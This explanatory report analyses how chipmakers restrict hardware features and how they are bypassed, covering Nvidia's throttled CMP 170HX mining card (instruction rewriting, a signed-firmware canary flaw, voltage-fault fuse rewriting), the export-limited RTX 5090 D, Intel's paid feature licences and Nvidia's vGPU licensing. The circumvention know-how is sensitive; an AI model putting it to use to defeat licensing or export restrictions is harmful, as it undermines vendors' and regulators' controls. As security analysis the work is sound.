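AI models mostly perform this calculation. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number called a weight and adds up the results, so a neuron with 4,096 inputs needs 4,096 multiply-adds. A language model with seven billion weights performs roughly seven billion of them for each word or part of a word it produces. Training repeats this over trillions of words and takes about twice as much additional work to correct the weights. Graphics and scientific simulations also rely heavily on multiply-adds, but Ethereum mining uses whole-number arithmetic.

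Nvidia seems to have limited the throttled instruction to one thirty-second of its full speed. A GA100 block can start 64 multiply-adds on 32-bit numbers in each clock cycle, and each counts as two operations, so 70 blocks running at 1.41 billion cycles per second should reach 12.63 TFLOPS. The reviewer measured 0.3948 TFLOPS, exactly one thirty-second of that. Whole-number arithmetic ran at 62.5 percent of the A100's speed, close to the 65 percent expected from the number of blocks, so Nvidia had throttled it little, if at all.

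The restriction did not affect miners, but it made almost any ready-made program for AI or science unusably slow, because GPU compilers use fused multiply-add automatically. At 0.39 TFLOPS, the card was slower than a good desktop processor. The reviewer at first suspected a hardware fault, because the 250-watt card drew only about 60 watts in a standard stress test.

The limits on memory and connection speed blocked other ways of using the card for AI. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so the card's 8 GB is enough for only half a billion weights. Larger models need many chips that constantly exchange results. NVLink on an A100 carries 300 gigabytes per second in each direction, about 350 times as much as the mining card's PCIe connection.

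### Programs rewritten to avoid the slow instruction

The throttle applied to one instruction, but a programmer can get nearly the same result with two others. When the reviewer changed a speed test to multiply and then add in separate instructions, the card reached 6.25 TFLOPS, about 16 times the throttled speed. This did not require defeating a security check, because the program used only instructions that Nvidia allowed to run normally.

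By the formula used for the mining limiter, (B − R) / (F − R), the workaround regained (6.25 − 0.39) / (12.63 − 0.39), or 48 percent of the lost speed. It avoided the throttle completely, but separate instructions do one operation each, while a fused instruction does two, so the same 70 blocks can manage at most 6.32 TFLOPS this way. The 6.25 TFLOPS it reached is close to that limit.

Half the arithmetic speed was enough for some programs. FluidX3D, which simulates the flow of liquids and gases, usually depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. On the mining card, it updated 2,276 million cells per second with the normal code and 7,684 million after the reviewer changed two lines. The $500 second-hand card was then 90 percent as fast at this work as a real A100, Nvidia's flagship, which updated 8,526 million cells per second.

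Whether the workaround is enough depends largely on how many operations a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. The card's measured memory bandwidth is 1,355 gigabytes per second, so the original throttle slows any program that does more than about 0.3 multiply-add operations per byte. Avoiding fused multiply-add raises that limit to 4.6. A language model writing text for one user needs two operations per weight, or one per byte if each weight takes up two bytes. That is between the two limits, so this kind of AI work could benefit a great deal. Training would still run slowly because it applies each weight it reads to many words at once, which takes far more operations per byte.

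Xing, an independent researcher, tested the workaround on AI programs in 2025 because export controls had made data-centre GPUs scarce in China, while retired mining cards were plentiful. Xing estimated that Nvidia had sold between 12,000 and 37,000 CMP 170HX cards, based on assumptions about how much of its mining revenue came from each model.

Xing ran a language model with 1.5 billion weights, small enough to fit in the card's 8 GB of memory, and compared its speed with an A100's, scaled down to the mining card's size. In reading a prompt, which involves many words at once and depends on arithmetic, the card reached only 14 to 45 percent of the expected speed, even with the workaround. In writing text, where memory matters more, it reached 50 to 78 percent with compressed versions of the model. The workaround at least doubled the prompt speed of the most heavily compressed version but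 did not speed up the uncompressed ones.

PyTorch, the framework most researchers use for training, gained nothing from the workaround. Nvidia had not throttled 16-bit arithmetic in the card's ordinary arithmetic units, which could perform about 50 TFLOPS, but PyTorch achieved only 6.3. Xing thought PyTorch would be hard to adapt because its codebase is so large. The reviewer had run into the same problem with scientific software, whose standard libraries contain hand-written code full of fused multiply-adds. Replacing these operations also changes the rounding, which can make some simulations unreliable.

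The first bypass therefore had to be repeated for each program, which required the source code and some skill. Calculations on 64-bit numbers stayed at about 3 percent of their proper speed, because Nvidia had also slowed the separate instructions for those. The bypass also couldn't unlock the hidden memory or speed up the slow connections, because no change to an ordinary program could affect them.

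### A memory error in the signed firmware

In 2023 the reviewer ruled out new firmware "for the foreseeable future", because the card would run only firmware that Nvidia had signed. This prediction was correct for about two and a half years.

In June 2026 Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, which describes a flaw in Nvidia's signed code. The card's fuses recorded what it was allowed to do, and privileged firmware read them at start-up and enforced the limits. Pry attacked the firmware without changing the fuses. King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) summarises the paper.

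The mistake was in the firmware code that checks signatures. It copied a signature from the host computer into a fixed-size space on the chip, but took the length of the copy from data that the owner could alter. A copy that was too long spilled into neighbouring memory and could overwrite the record of where the program should continue. A standard defence is a canary, a known value stored next to that record. Before continuing, the program compares the canary with a reference copy and stops if they differ, since a difference means that memory has been overwritten. Nvidia's firmware had a canary, but kept the reference copy in writable memory that the same spill could reach. An attacker could overwrite both with the same value and pass the check.

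The flawed code was genuine and the card accepted it, so Pry didn't need to steal a key or forge a signature. Controlling that code gave Pry access to storage locations whose values override the fuses, much like the "virtual fuse" in Nvidia's patent for activation licences. Pry could then replace the settings that throttled the arithmetic and hid the memory, without physically changing the card.

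Tom's Hardware reported on 18 August that a public tool raised the usable memory of the 8 GB card to 64 GB and that of the 10 GB card to 40 GB, with no changes to the hardware. The tool turned the flaw into a class break. The first bypass had required a programmer for every application, but anyone who could install a modified driver could use the second and then run ordinary AI software unchanged.

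Krohn (2026) described an exploit of the same kind in *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk at a hacker conference in Darmstadt on 13 September. Nvidia encrypts this firmware, which should make mistakes in it harder to find. But the company also distributed a test version, and Krohn's group guessed its key and could then read the code.

#### Conflicting figures for speed and memory

Published figures for the software unlock differ widely. King of Computer Media reports 94 TFLOPS for 32-bit arithmetic and an increase of about 31 times, but 31 times the original 0.39 TFLOPS is only about 12. The lower figure is much more plausible, since the 70 enabled blocks have a theoretical maximum of 12.63 TFLOPS and even a retail A100 reaches 19.5.

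Krohn's figure of 200 TFLOPS probably refers to the tensor cores, a different part of the chip that multiplies whole grids of numbers at once. An A100's tensor cores are advertised at 312 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, and 70 of its 108 processing blocks would give 202. If so, the second bypass recovered the circuits that matter most for training AI, which had seemed useless in the reviewer's tests.

Sources disagree about how much memory the 10 GB card physically has. According to King of Computer Media, Pry expanded it to 80 GB and confirmed this by writing different values to every address and reading them back. Kate writes that the 10 GB card has only about 40 GB physically present, while the 8 GB card has about 80 GB. Owners' experience supports Kate. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an experimental setting made the 10 GB card show 80 GB, but that programs froze or failed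 when they used more than about 40 GB. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* also warns that some cards of both types are stable only at lower capacities, so the capacity a card shows is weak evidence that the memory works.

Krohn and Kate also disagree about where the restrictions came from. Krohn's group installed the mining card's firmware on an engineering sample of the A100 and concluded that firmware, not fuses, had imposed the limits on speed and memory. The test shows that the firmware could impose them on a chip without the mining card's fuses, but the mining card may have had fuses set as well, and Kate's later results are hard to explain unless it did.

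#### What the software could not unlock

The software unlock did not restore the disabled blocks. It raised the PCIe connection by one generation, but Pry found no way to enable PCIe 3.0 or faster. Using all 16 lanes still required soldering the missing capacitors onto the board. Error correction inside the memory chips also remained unavailable. Pry described these as limits that nobody had yet bypassed, not as limits proven secure.

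### Voltage faults and permanent fuses

Fault injection means physically disturbing a chip so that it malfunctions at a useful moment. A chip reads its fuses as electrical signals, and a sudden change in the supply voltage can make it misread them. On 10 November 2026 Kate published a way to use this against the GA100's fuses.

Some of the fuses control which parts of the chip are on, and others restrict who may change those settings. Popular AI explains that a brief drop in voltage at start-up could make the fuse controller misread some of its settings. The chip therefore failed to read its own protection correctly, which briefly let Kate write new fuses. The new fuses stayed in place permanently after the fault ended.

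This did much more than the software unlock. One of Kate's cards ran with 124 blocks and 80 GB of memory. It reached 22.8 TFLOPS on 32-bit multiply-add, 58 times the speed of the card as sold, and 11.3 TFLOPS on 64-bit arithmetic, which had been almost unusable. Two cards also communicated over NVLink. Kate writes that the same method can unlock PCIe 4.0, the video units and the feature for dividing one GPU among several users, but had not tested the last two. The speed test ran over PCIe 3.0.

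| Stage | 32-bit multiply-add or equivalent | Usable memory | Main limits that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold, 2021 | 0.39 TFLOPS | 8 or 10 GB | All |
| Rewritten programs, 2023 | 6.25 TFLOPS | 8 or 10 GB | Memory, connections, 64-bit arithmetic, most existing software |
| Firmware flaw, June 2026 | About 12 TFLOPS | 64 GB on the 8 GB card, 40 GB on the 10 GB card | Disabled blocks, PCIe 3.0 and faster |
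| Voltage faults, November 2026 | 22.8 TFLOPS | Up to 80 GB on the 8 GB card | Faulty blocks and memory, parts missing from the board |

The last row makes the earlier bypasses look less effective. If full speed is what 70 blocks can do, rewriting programs regained 48 percent of the lost speed and the firmware flaw regained nearly all of it. If full speed is the 22.8 TFLOPS that Kate's card eventually delivered, they regained only 26 and 52 percent. An outsider in 2023 could not have known how many of the disabled blocks worked, or therefore how much speed the restriction was taking away.

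#### The claim that the card beats an A100

In Kate's main speed test, which used 16-bit numbers, the unlocked card reached 85.9 TFLOPS and a retail A100 reached 72.5. News sites repeated the claim that an old mining card had become faster than an A100. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, objected that the claim "rests on a single benchmark".

The result is believable, because the unlocked card had 124 blocks and the A100 has 108, which would give the card a 15 percent lead at the same clock speed, close to the measured 18 percent. But the test used the ordinary arithmetic units, and most AI work runs on the tensor cores. Popular AI points out that tensor core speed and language model performance need separate tests. In the same benchmark, the card with only the software unlock scored 50.1 TFLOPS. Nvidia had never throttled this kind of arithmetic, so the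 test also shows little about how much the software unlock helped.

A user training a model on several cards would care as much about the connections between them. Popular AI notes that PCIe 4.0 and NVLink can require further soldering and software even after the memory works. For now, the card is probably about as capable as an A100 for work that fits on a single card.

#### How far the hardware bypass could spread

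*An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at $8, and another developer had adapted the method to a common hobbyist circuit board. Labour and risk are bigger obstacles than price. Popular AI describes one hobbyist who succeeded on 15 November after nearly 15 hours of work with help from AI coding tools, getting 126 blocks. Other owners reported failures while writing the fuses, a step that can't be reversed.

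The result also depends on the card. Kate found 80 GB of working memory on nine of the ten 8 GB cards she examined and 64 GB on the tenth, which is no more than the software method gives on that card. Ten cards from one person are too few to establish a reliable success rate.

This bypass has to be repeated on each card, though the same method works on every card of the model. Someone with a single card may well be better off with the software unlock, which is reversible and takes much less work. At 15 hours per card, a business would need 15,000 hours of labour for a thousand cards, though practice and better tools should reduce that a lot.

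### Why writing more fuses could remove a restriction

Fuses seem ideal for a permanent restriction because nobody can practically erase them, but this depends on whether writing a fuse always makes the chip more restricted.

Kate argued that in a secure design a blown fuse "should always induce a more restrictive state", but found several functions on the GA100 where blowing another fuse gave the owner more access.

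As a simplified example, suppose a chip has one fuse per block, and writing that fuse turns the block off. An attacker who can write fuses can turn off more blocks but can never turn one back on. Now suppose the maker adds a second fuse per block that makes the chip ignore the first. Writing the second fuse turns the block back on and leaves the first unchanged. The restriction then depends entirely on who can write the second fuse, even though both fuses are physically permanent.

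Nvidia had plausible reasons to want such an arrangement. If the factory disables the wrong block, it can correct the error instead of scrapping the die, as a strictly one-way design would sometimes have required. Nvidia also makes almost twenty products from one die, so it benefits from being able to change its plans late.

One-way fuses would not have stopped voltage faults altogether. An attacker might still make the chip misread a fuse, but the effect would last only until the next start, so the attacker would need to repeat the fault at every start without crashing the chip. This would be a nuisance on one computer but a serious problem in a data centre with thousands of chips. The actual design allowed permanent exceptions to be written, so a momentary error could unlock the chip permanently.

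Leaving the hardware out would have been an even stronger restriction. The CMP 170HX contained up to 80 GB of memory that its buyers were never supposed to use, presumably because Nvidia already had the packaged chips. Nvidia did omit some parts, such as the capacitors and the NVLink components, but these were small and cheap, so having to obtain and solder them only slowed owners down. Memory built into the same package as the die would be far harder to add.

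### What Nvidia can repair and which other chips are affected

Nvidia can fix the firmware mistake in future drivers, but the vulnerable version still has a valid signature, so owners can keep using it, as miners could with the driver that lacked the mining limit. The weakness to voltage faults comes from how the chip reads its fuses. A maker might reduce it in a new chip, for example by reading the fuses several times and comparing the results, but cannot change the circuits in chips already sold.

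Kate first reported the findings to Nvidia's product security team, and published them only after another researcher had independently discovered the same weakness. The two discoveries came within a short time, which suggests that the flaw was not especially hard to find once people had a reason to look, as the software unlock had just made the card popular.

The hardware flaw is in the GA100 die, so it could also affect the A100 and other products that use that die. An A100 owner might in principle enable some of the 20 blocks that Nvidia disabled, but the gain would be small and a ruined card would be expensive to replace. Kate's work does not show that other dies have the same weakness.

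King of Computer Media connects the firmware flaw with confidential computing, in which a GPU is supposed to keep a customer's data and AI model secret even from the machine's owner. The H100 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer this. It relies on trustworthy privileged firmware, so a similar memory error in those chips would be serious. But those generations start from a separate security processor. Pry's attack on a GA100 card is a reason to examine their firmware, but it doesn't show that the same attack works on them.

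### The RTX 5090 D: a smaller cut for an export limit

Nvidia released the RTX 5090 D in China in January 2025, because US export rules barred it from selling the ordinary RTX 5090 there without a licence. Both cards have 170 processing blocks, 32 GB of memory and a 575-watt power limit. The published difference is in AI speed, which Nvidia rates at 3,352 trillion operations per second (TOPS) for the RTX 5090 and 2,375 for the RTX 5090 D. These ratings are for operations on 4-bit numbers in the tensor cores.

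The lower number makes sense once one works through the export rule. For gaming cards, the rule set a limit of 4,800 on a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies the operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operand. Nvidia's advertised ratings assume that the chip can skip half of the calculations because they involve zeros. The rule does not count that shortcut, so the ratings have to be halved first:

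- RTX 5090: 3,352 / 2 × 4 = 6,704
- RTX 5090 D: 2,375 / 2 × 4 = 4,750

The Chinese card comes in just under the limit, by about 1 percent. Nvidia evidently removed as little as it could.

A cut of 29 percent is much smaller than the 32-fold throttle on the CMP 170HX, and many AI users would not notice it. A language model with 4-bit weights that writes text for one person performs four operations for each byte it reads. The card's memory supplies 1,792 gigabytes per second, so the model can use only about 7 trillion of the nearly 1,190 trillion operations per second available. In this idealised calculation, the RTX 5090 D falls behind the RTX 5090 only when it serves more than about 166 people at once. Training and image generation depend more on arithmetic and should lose more. Early reviews found the two cards about equally fast in games, as expected given the parts left unchanged.

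#### The reported three-second lock

A much more drastic claim, from a hardware forum, was that the RTX 5090 D would recognise AI work and lock itself within three seconds. Nvidia's specifications describe a lower speed but no such lock. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the card's advertised AI rating and with Nvidia's DLSS feature, which runs neural networks on the tensor cores for hours at a time to improve the picture in games. A lock would have to distinguish those networks from forbidden ones within seconds, which is harder than the mining limiter's task of recognising a single public algorithm. A forum post is not enough to establish that Nvidia solved this problem, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

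Nvidia has not explained whether it enforces the published cut with fuses, firmware or both. No bypass seems to have become widely known, but this is weak evidence that the restriction is secure, because owners have less reason to look for one than owners of the CMP 170HX did. A perfect bypass would raise the AI speed by at most 41 percent, and for many uses by almost nothing. Owners of the CMP 170HX stood to gain about ten times the memory and more than thirty times the arithmetic speed.

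#### Less memory on the V2

In August 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090 D V2. It kept the AI rating of 2,375 TOPS, but its memory was cut from 32 GB to 24 GB and its memory bandwidth from 1,792 to 1,344 gigabytes per second. That spring, US officials had begun requiring licences for some chips based on their memory bandwidth. The reported threshold was 1,400 gigabytes per second, so the V2 was again just below a limit.

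The new limit affects different work from the old one. Memory speed determines how fast a model generates text for one user, so the V2 should be up to 25 percent slower at this than the first RTX 5090 D, although both have the same arithmetic rating. The V2 also cannot hold models that need between 24 and 32 GB unless the user compresses them further or moves part of them to the computer's slower main memory.

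An owner would also find it harder to add memory to the V2 than to unlock the hidden memory of the CMP 170HX. The V2's 24 GB corresponds to twelve 2 GB memory chips where the original card has sixteen, so no software can unlock the other 8 GB. Someone would have to solder on more chips and get the die and its firmware to use them. Workshops in China have done comparable work on the older RTX 4090, doubling its memory from 24 to 48 GB, so missing chips are not an absolute barrier either. But the work has to be repeated on each card, with skilled labour and new components.

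## Selling features by activation licence: Intel's two attempts

Intel has twice let customers pay to unlock disabled parts of a chip, an option Nvidia never gave owners of the CMP 170HX. In 2010 it began selling $50 codes that made a cheap desktop processor faster, and in 2023 it began selling licences for extra features in its Xeon server processors. Intel dropped both programmes. No bypass of either seems to have become widely known, which may be because the locks were good, but few people had much reason to attack them.

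### The 2010 Upgrade Service

The Intel Upgrade Service started in September 2010 with one desktop processor, the Pentium G6951. Buyers of a $50 card got a code, entered it in an Intel program and restarted the computer. According to TechPowerUp, Intel's activation server checked the code. *Intel to Offer CPU Upgrades via Software for Selected Models* (Vättö, 2011) describes how the upgrade added 1 MB of cache (fast memory on the chip) and Hyper-Threading, which lets each core work on two tasks at once. The processor's model number then changed to G6952.

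The upgrade was poor value for anyone who wanted the extra speed from the start. TechPowerUp put the price of the processor at $99, so the processor and upgrade together cost $149. The Register's *Intel trials downloadable CPU upgrades* (2010) estimated that a careful shopper could get a computer with Hyper-Threading for less than $50 extra. It suggested that Intel was probably aiming at people who had owned their computer for a year or two and did not want to open it up or replace it.

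Intel presented the service as offering choice and flexibility. Burt (2010), in *Intel to Pilot Chip Upgrade Program*, quotes the blogger Cory Doctorow, who objected that the service made customers licensees of a product they had bought. Doctorow also wondered whether Intel would sue someone who worked out how to unlock the chip without paying.

In 2011 Intel added several more models, with upgrades that included higher clock speeds, and let resellers set the price. An Intel spokesperson told CRN (*Intel Adds Core i3, Pentium Processors To Upgrade Service Program*) that the 2010 pilot had a "generally positive" reception and cost almost nothing to run. A vice president at one computer builder doubted that the benefits were worth the administrative work. Some accounts say the service ended in 2011, while WikiChip's *Intel Upgrade Service* gives 2013.

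### What On Demand sold

Intel's second attempt was for businesses. The company unveiled it in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon and later renamed it Intel On Demand. It covered the 4th and 5th generations of Xeon processors, which contain several accelerators, circuits that each do one kind of job faster, or with less power, than the general-purpose cores. Intel switched some accelerators off in certain models and sold licences to turn them on.

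| Feature | What it does | How Intel sold it |
|---|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | Encrypts and compresses data | Communications and storage suite |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Distributes queued work among the cores | Communications and storage suite |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | Moves data between memory, storage and network | Part of some versions of both suites |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up database queries | Analytics suite |
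| Software Guard Extensions, 512 GB | Keeps chosen code and data in private, encrypted memory | Security upgrade |
| Virtual RAID on CPU | Combines several drives, for instance to survive the failure of one | Separate licence in three versions, 5th generation only |

According to Intel's product page, customers could pay once to have a feature activated, either in the factory or after purchase, or pay for a metered service based on use. Server makers and hosting companies handled the sales. HPE and phoenixNAP offered metered use, Supermicro offered activation, and Lenovo offered both. There seems to be no public price list for the licences.

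Activation licences appealed to Intel partly for manufacturing reasons. OSnews reported at the launch that the company could ship fewer processor models and still charge for each feature. Intel also argued that customers could treat the features as a running cost instead of paying for everything up front.

### How a licence turns on a feature

Lenovo's *Using Intel on Demand* (2024) describes the process from the customer's side, and documentation for the Linux kernel (2022) covers what reaches the processor. Together they give the following sequence for a feature that a customer buys later:

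1. The processor leaves the factory with the feature built in but switched off. It carries its own identification number, the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN).
2. The customer orders the feature and receives an authorisation code by email. The code is proof of purchase and cannot unlock anything by itself.
3. The customer enters the code on Lenovo's website, along with the server's model, its serial number and the PPIN. The website produces an activation key, which is a file for that one processor.
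4. The customer loads the file using the server's management software. The processor needs two things: a certificate for the key that signs licences, and the licence itself.
5. The processor uses the certificate to check the licence. If the check succeeds, the processor updates its configuration and keeps the licence in its own permanent memory.
6. The customer turns the server off and on again, and the feature becomes available.
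7. The customer can read back a "state certificate" listing the licences on the processor, and can send it to Lenovo.

The processor itself makes the decision in step 5. *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022), an Intel engineer's submission of the Linux driver, explains that the driver only forwards requests to the hardware, which authenticates them. Replacing the driver therefore doesn't bypass the check, whereas a different driver was enough to remove Nvidia's first mining limiter. A one-time licence also keeps working without further contact with the seller, unlike one that depends on a licence server.

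Each licence contains a licence number, the PPIN and a list of the features to enable (Intel, 2022). Intel calls each entry in that list a "fuse bundle", which suggests that a licence overrides settings held in fuses, as in Nvidia's patent, although Intel does not state this explicitly in the documentation.

The processor stores a hash of the signing key, and each licence includes the full key. Presumably the processor hashes that key and compares the result with the stored hash, so it would reject a licence that an owner had signed with a different key. Installing a different certificate first should not work either, because the processor also authenticates certificates and counts the failures.

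A signed licence names one processor, so a leaked copy is useless on any other. Lenovo's guide lists an error message for a licence with the wrong PPIN. A leaked signing key, however, would be a class break, because it could be used to sign licences for every processor that trusts it. Intel's documentation calls this the "OEM's" key, and "OEM" usually means the server maker. If each server maker had its own key, a theft from one might unlock only that company's servers.

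#### Limits on repeated attempts

The processor also limits how many times a licence can fail before someone has to cut the power. The limit is a three-bit number, so it is at most seven. It adds little protection against guessing, since nobody could guess a valid signature even with unlimited attempts. It could help more against fault injection, which may take thousands of tries. If one try in 10,000 succeeded, an attacker with seven tries per restart would need about 1,430 restarts on average. At five minutes each, that is about 119 hours for one processor, though a dedicated test board could probably restart it much faster.

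#### Moving a licence to a new processor

Lenovo lets customers transfer a licence from a failed processor to its replacement. The customer enters the PPINs of both processors on the website and downloads a new key. None of the steps Lenovo lists switches off the feature on the old processor, so a dishonest customer might report a working processor as broken and end up with the feature on both.

Lenovo may well guard against this, for example by limiting transfers or checking the state reports, which its guide describes as optional. But cryptography on the new processor cannot prove that the old one has stopped working. Honest customers need a rule that allows for repairs, and that rule is a possible weak point in any licence tied to one chip.

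### Counting use on the chip

For metered licences, the processor has a main counter that records how long it has had power and a separate time counter for each metered feature. By default, they count in seconds. Over 30 days of continuous running, the main counter would rise by 2,592,000. If a feature's counter rose by 648,000 in the same period, the customer would owe for 180 hours, or a quarter of the month.

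These readings measure time, so they are a poor guide to how much work the feature did. An hour of light encryption could produce the same reading as an hour of heavy encryption.

A provider also needs to know that nobody has altered the meter readings on their way from the chip. Intel's documentation describes an attestation service for this, in which the processor proves its identity and supplies a hash of its stored meter record, signed if requested. An altered reading would not match the hash.

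Attestation cannot force an owner to send the reading. The documented licence format has no field for an expiry date, so a metered feature presumably stays on if the reports stop. The provider would notice the missing reports and could then demand payment or end the contract. Metering on this design works best when the person with an incentive to cheat does not have the machine. The problem is smaller for a company such as phoenixNAP, which rents out servers that it controls and can read the meters itself.

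### How On Demand ended

Intel archived the public code repository for On Demand on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot. Archiving makes a repository read-only, though anyone may still copy it. The news site Phoronix later noticed the change and found that Intel had also removed most of the programme's web pages, leaving some older PDFs. Killian writes in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* that Xeon 6, the next generation of processors, does not have On Demand.

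Intel made no formal announcement that the programme had ended, but it is safe to infer this from these signs. The end of the programme should not affect customers who have already activated a feature, because the licence is on the processor. They could have trouble if the processor fails after the server maker has stopped issuing new keys.

Intel has not explained the decision in public either, and the published reasons are commentators' guesses:

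- **Customers resented paying twice.** Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* describes this as the main complaint, since the accelerators were physically present in processors that customers had already bought. It also considers it unclear whether On Demand ever took off.
- **Large cloud companies were not interested.** TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* states this as a fact but gives no sales figures and names no customer. TechRadar credits its story to TechPowerUp, which made the same argument, so the two reports are not independent.
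- **The administration cost too much.** Byrne, in *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It*, predicted soon after the launch that the programme would fade for this reason. Small buyers would not accept the overhead, and large buyers could spread it over many servers but did not need to upgrade later.

Byrne's explanation is the most convincing, because Byrne made the prediction before the outcome was known and Lenovo's procedure supports it. A business with 50 two-processor servers would have to match 100 activation keys to 100 PPINs, install them all and restart every server. A large company could automate this, but it could also order the right processors in the first place. Resentment alone is a weaker explanation, because chip makers had been selling processors with disabled features for years and customers kept buying them.

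### Why no bypass is known

Killian ended the article on On Demand's demise by hoping that someone would find a "jailbreak" for the locked processors, so Killian evidently did not know of one. A private or less publicised bypass could still exist. There are two plausible explanations for why no bypass is well known, and the difference between them matters because some proposals for AI chips cite On Demand as a model.

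#### A sound design

In theory, On Demand avoids several of the weaknesses that let people bypass Nvidia's restrictions, because the processor checks the licence itself and does not have to infer what a program is doing.

The documentation cannot show whether Intel implemented the design correctly. The firmware has to read files supplied by the owner, and an error in that kind of code let people bypass the restrictions on the CMP 170HX mining card almost five years after its release. The 4th generation Xeon is less than four years old, and its record so far is no better than the mining card's was at the same age.

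Even less is known about the 2010 service. Intel's server checked the code, but no comparable public account describes what the processor itself checked afterwards. No bypass is known, and that is almost the only evidence that the service's lock worked well.

#### Too little reward

A perfect bypass of the 2010 service would have saved $50 per computer, or less for someone who could have bought a better processor instead. If finding it had taken $100,000 of skilled labour, 2,000 owners would have had to use it to recover that cost. Hobbyists often do such work unpaid, but this bypass would have given them only a modest gain in speed.

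The value of a bypass for On Demand is harder to estimate without prices, but it was probably limited because customers had alternatives. They could buy a processor with the features already on, or use ordinary cores to compress data or search a database less efficiently. Businesses also have more to lose than hobbyists, and few would risk their support contract or a dispute with a supplier to save a licence fee on a server that their customers depend on.

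Even without a financial reward, security researchers build reputations by breaking well-known products, and a flaw in Intel's licensing system would have attracted attention. That makes it more likely that someone looked for one, but researchers rarely publish failed attempts.

#### Why silence is weak evidence

Some invented probabilities show how little can be learned from a lock that few people attacked. Suppose a strong lock has a 95 percent chance of going four years without a public bypass. A weak lock has an 80 percent chance if hardly anyone attacks it, but only a 10 percent chance if many skilled people do. Someone who starts out thinking that the lock is equally likely to be strong or weak should then update as follows:

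- with few attackers, the probability that it is strong rises from 50 to 54 percent, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54
- with many attackers, it rises to 90 percent, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.90

On Demand is probably much closer to the first case. Its design rules out the easiest methods, such as sharing a licence file, which would have put off casual attackers. But the more likely reason that nobody is known to have gone further is that the reward was low.

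Better evidence could change this judgement. Figures from Intel on how many processors it shipped with features switched off, how many licences it sold and at what price would show how much money a bypass could have saved. A detailed report from a capable team that had attacked the mechanism and failed would count in favour of the design. It would count strongly against the design if researchers broke the same firmware for another purpose and found they could also switch on features.

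The reward for bypassing the lock may also change without anyone planning it, as it did for the CMP 170HX once used cards were cheap. Companies will eventually sell off their 4th and 5th generation Xeon servers, and if nobody sells licences by then, a bypass will be the only way for the new owners to use the locked features. If many of them want those features and still can't get them, the lock's design would better explain why it has lasted. A quick bypass would suggest that it had lasted mainly because so few people had tried to break it.

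## Checks made by the driver: Nvidia's GPU virtualisation licences

Like Intel, Nvidia sells licences for a feature its chips already have, in this case sharing one graphics card among several users. Intel's processors checked each activation licence themselves, but Nvidia left most of the checking to drivers on the customer's own computers. In April 2021 hobbyists published a modification that removed one of these checks for many gaming cards. It does not seem to have worked reliably on newer generations, and businesses kept paying for licences anyway.

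### Sharing one card among several machines

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system and programs. One physical server, called the host, can run dozens of them, so a company can keep its employees' desktops in a data centre. Nvidia's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share one GPU. Each machine gets a fixed portion of the card's memory, and the machines usually take turns using its processing blocks. An A40, a data-centre card with 48 GB of memory, could serve twelve machines with 4 GB each.

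Pass-through, a simpler arrangement, gives a whole card to one virtual machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack*, Nvidia had begun to allow pass-through on gaming cards shortly before the bypass appeared. Nvidia reserved sharing one card among several virtual machines for certain data-centre and professional models.

Sharing a GPU costs Nvidia money to support. Tom's Hardware says it takes a lot of extra software, which Nvidia has to test with the makers of professional programs. A reply on Nvidia's behalf in the forum thread *vGPU for consumer hardware* adds that some features, such as moving a running virtual machine between servers, take effort to develop and maintain. These costs are a good reason to charge for the software and to refuse support for gaming cards, but product segmentation better explains why the driver refuses to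 run on those cards at all, since a business that could share a gaming card would have less need for a data-centre one.

Nvidia's driver on the host shares only approved card models between virtual machines, and its driver inside each virtual machine checks for a licence. Nvidia's suggested prices are $10 a year per user for streamed applications, $50 for an office desktop and $250 for a professional graphics workstation. Customers pay for the largest number of people using the software at once, so a company with 500 employees, at most 300 of whom connect at once, needs 300 licences. That would cost $15,000 a year for office desktops or $75,000 for workstations.

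### How an unlicensed machine slows down

A virtual machine normally borrows a licence from a licence server at startup and returns it at shutdown. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software Quick Start Guide* explains that the server can run in Nvidia's cloud or on the customer's premises. Hobbyists have written programs that imitate a licence server, but there are no reliable figures on how many people use them.

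A machine that fails to get a licence still works, but it slows down in stages. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software Client Licensing* (2024) lists the limits, including those on CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general computations, including AI, on a GPU.

| Time since the machine started | Graphics | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| From 20 minutes | At most 15 frames per second | CUDA programs run more slowly |
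| From 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second, and some programs fail | CUDA stops working |

An office desktop is unpleasant but usable at 15 frames per second. At 3, the screen can take a third of a second to show a mouse movement, which few people would tolerate for a whole working day.

Nvidia was stricter in release 5 of the software, whose guide says that an unlicensed machine was limited to 3 frames per second and had no CUDA from the moment it started. The later grace period protects paying customers, whose work would otherwise stop whenever a licence server failed. Nvidia's *Licensing* page describes two grace periods for the version of vGPU meant for AI and other computation. A machine that never had a licence runs at full speed for 20 minutes and then drops to an "idle level". One that had a licence and lost contact with the server keeps full speed for seven days by default.

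This leniency also helps people who have not paid, because a job that finishes within 20 minutes of the machine starting never reaches the limit. Nvidia evidently chose to allow some unlicensed use rather than slow down legitimate customers, much as its mining limiter had to avoid slowing games.

### Uses that rely on the agreement alone

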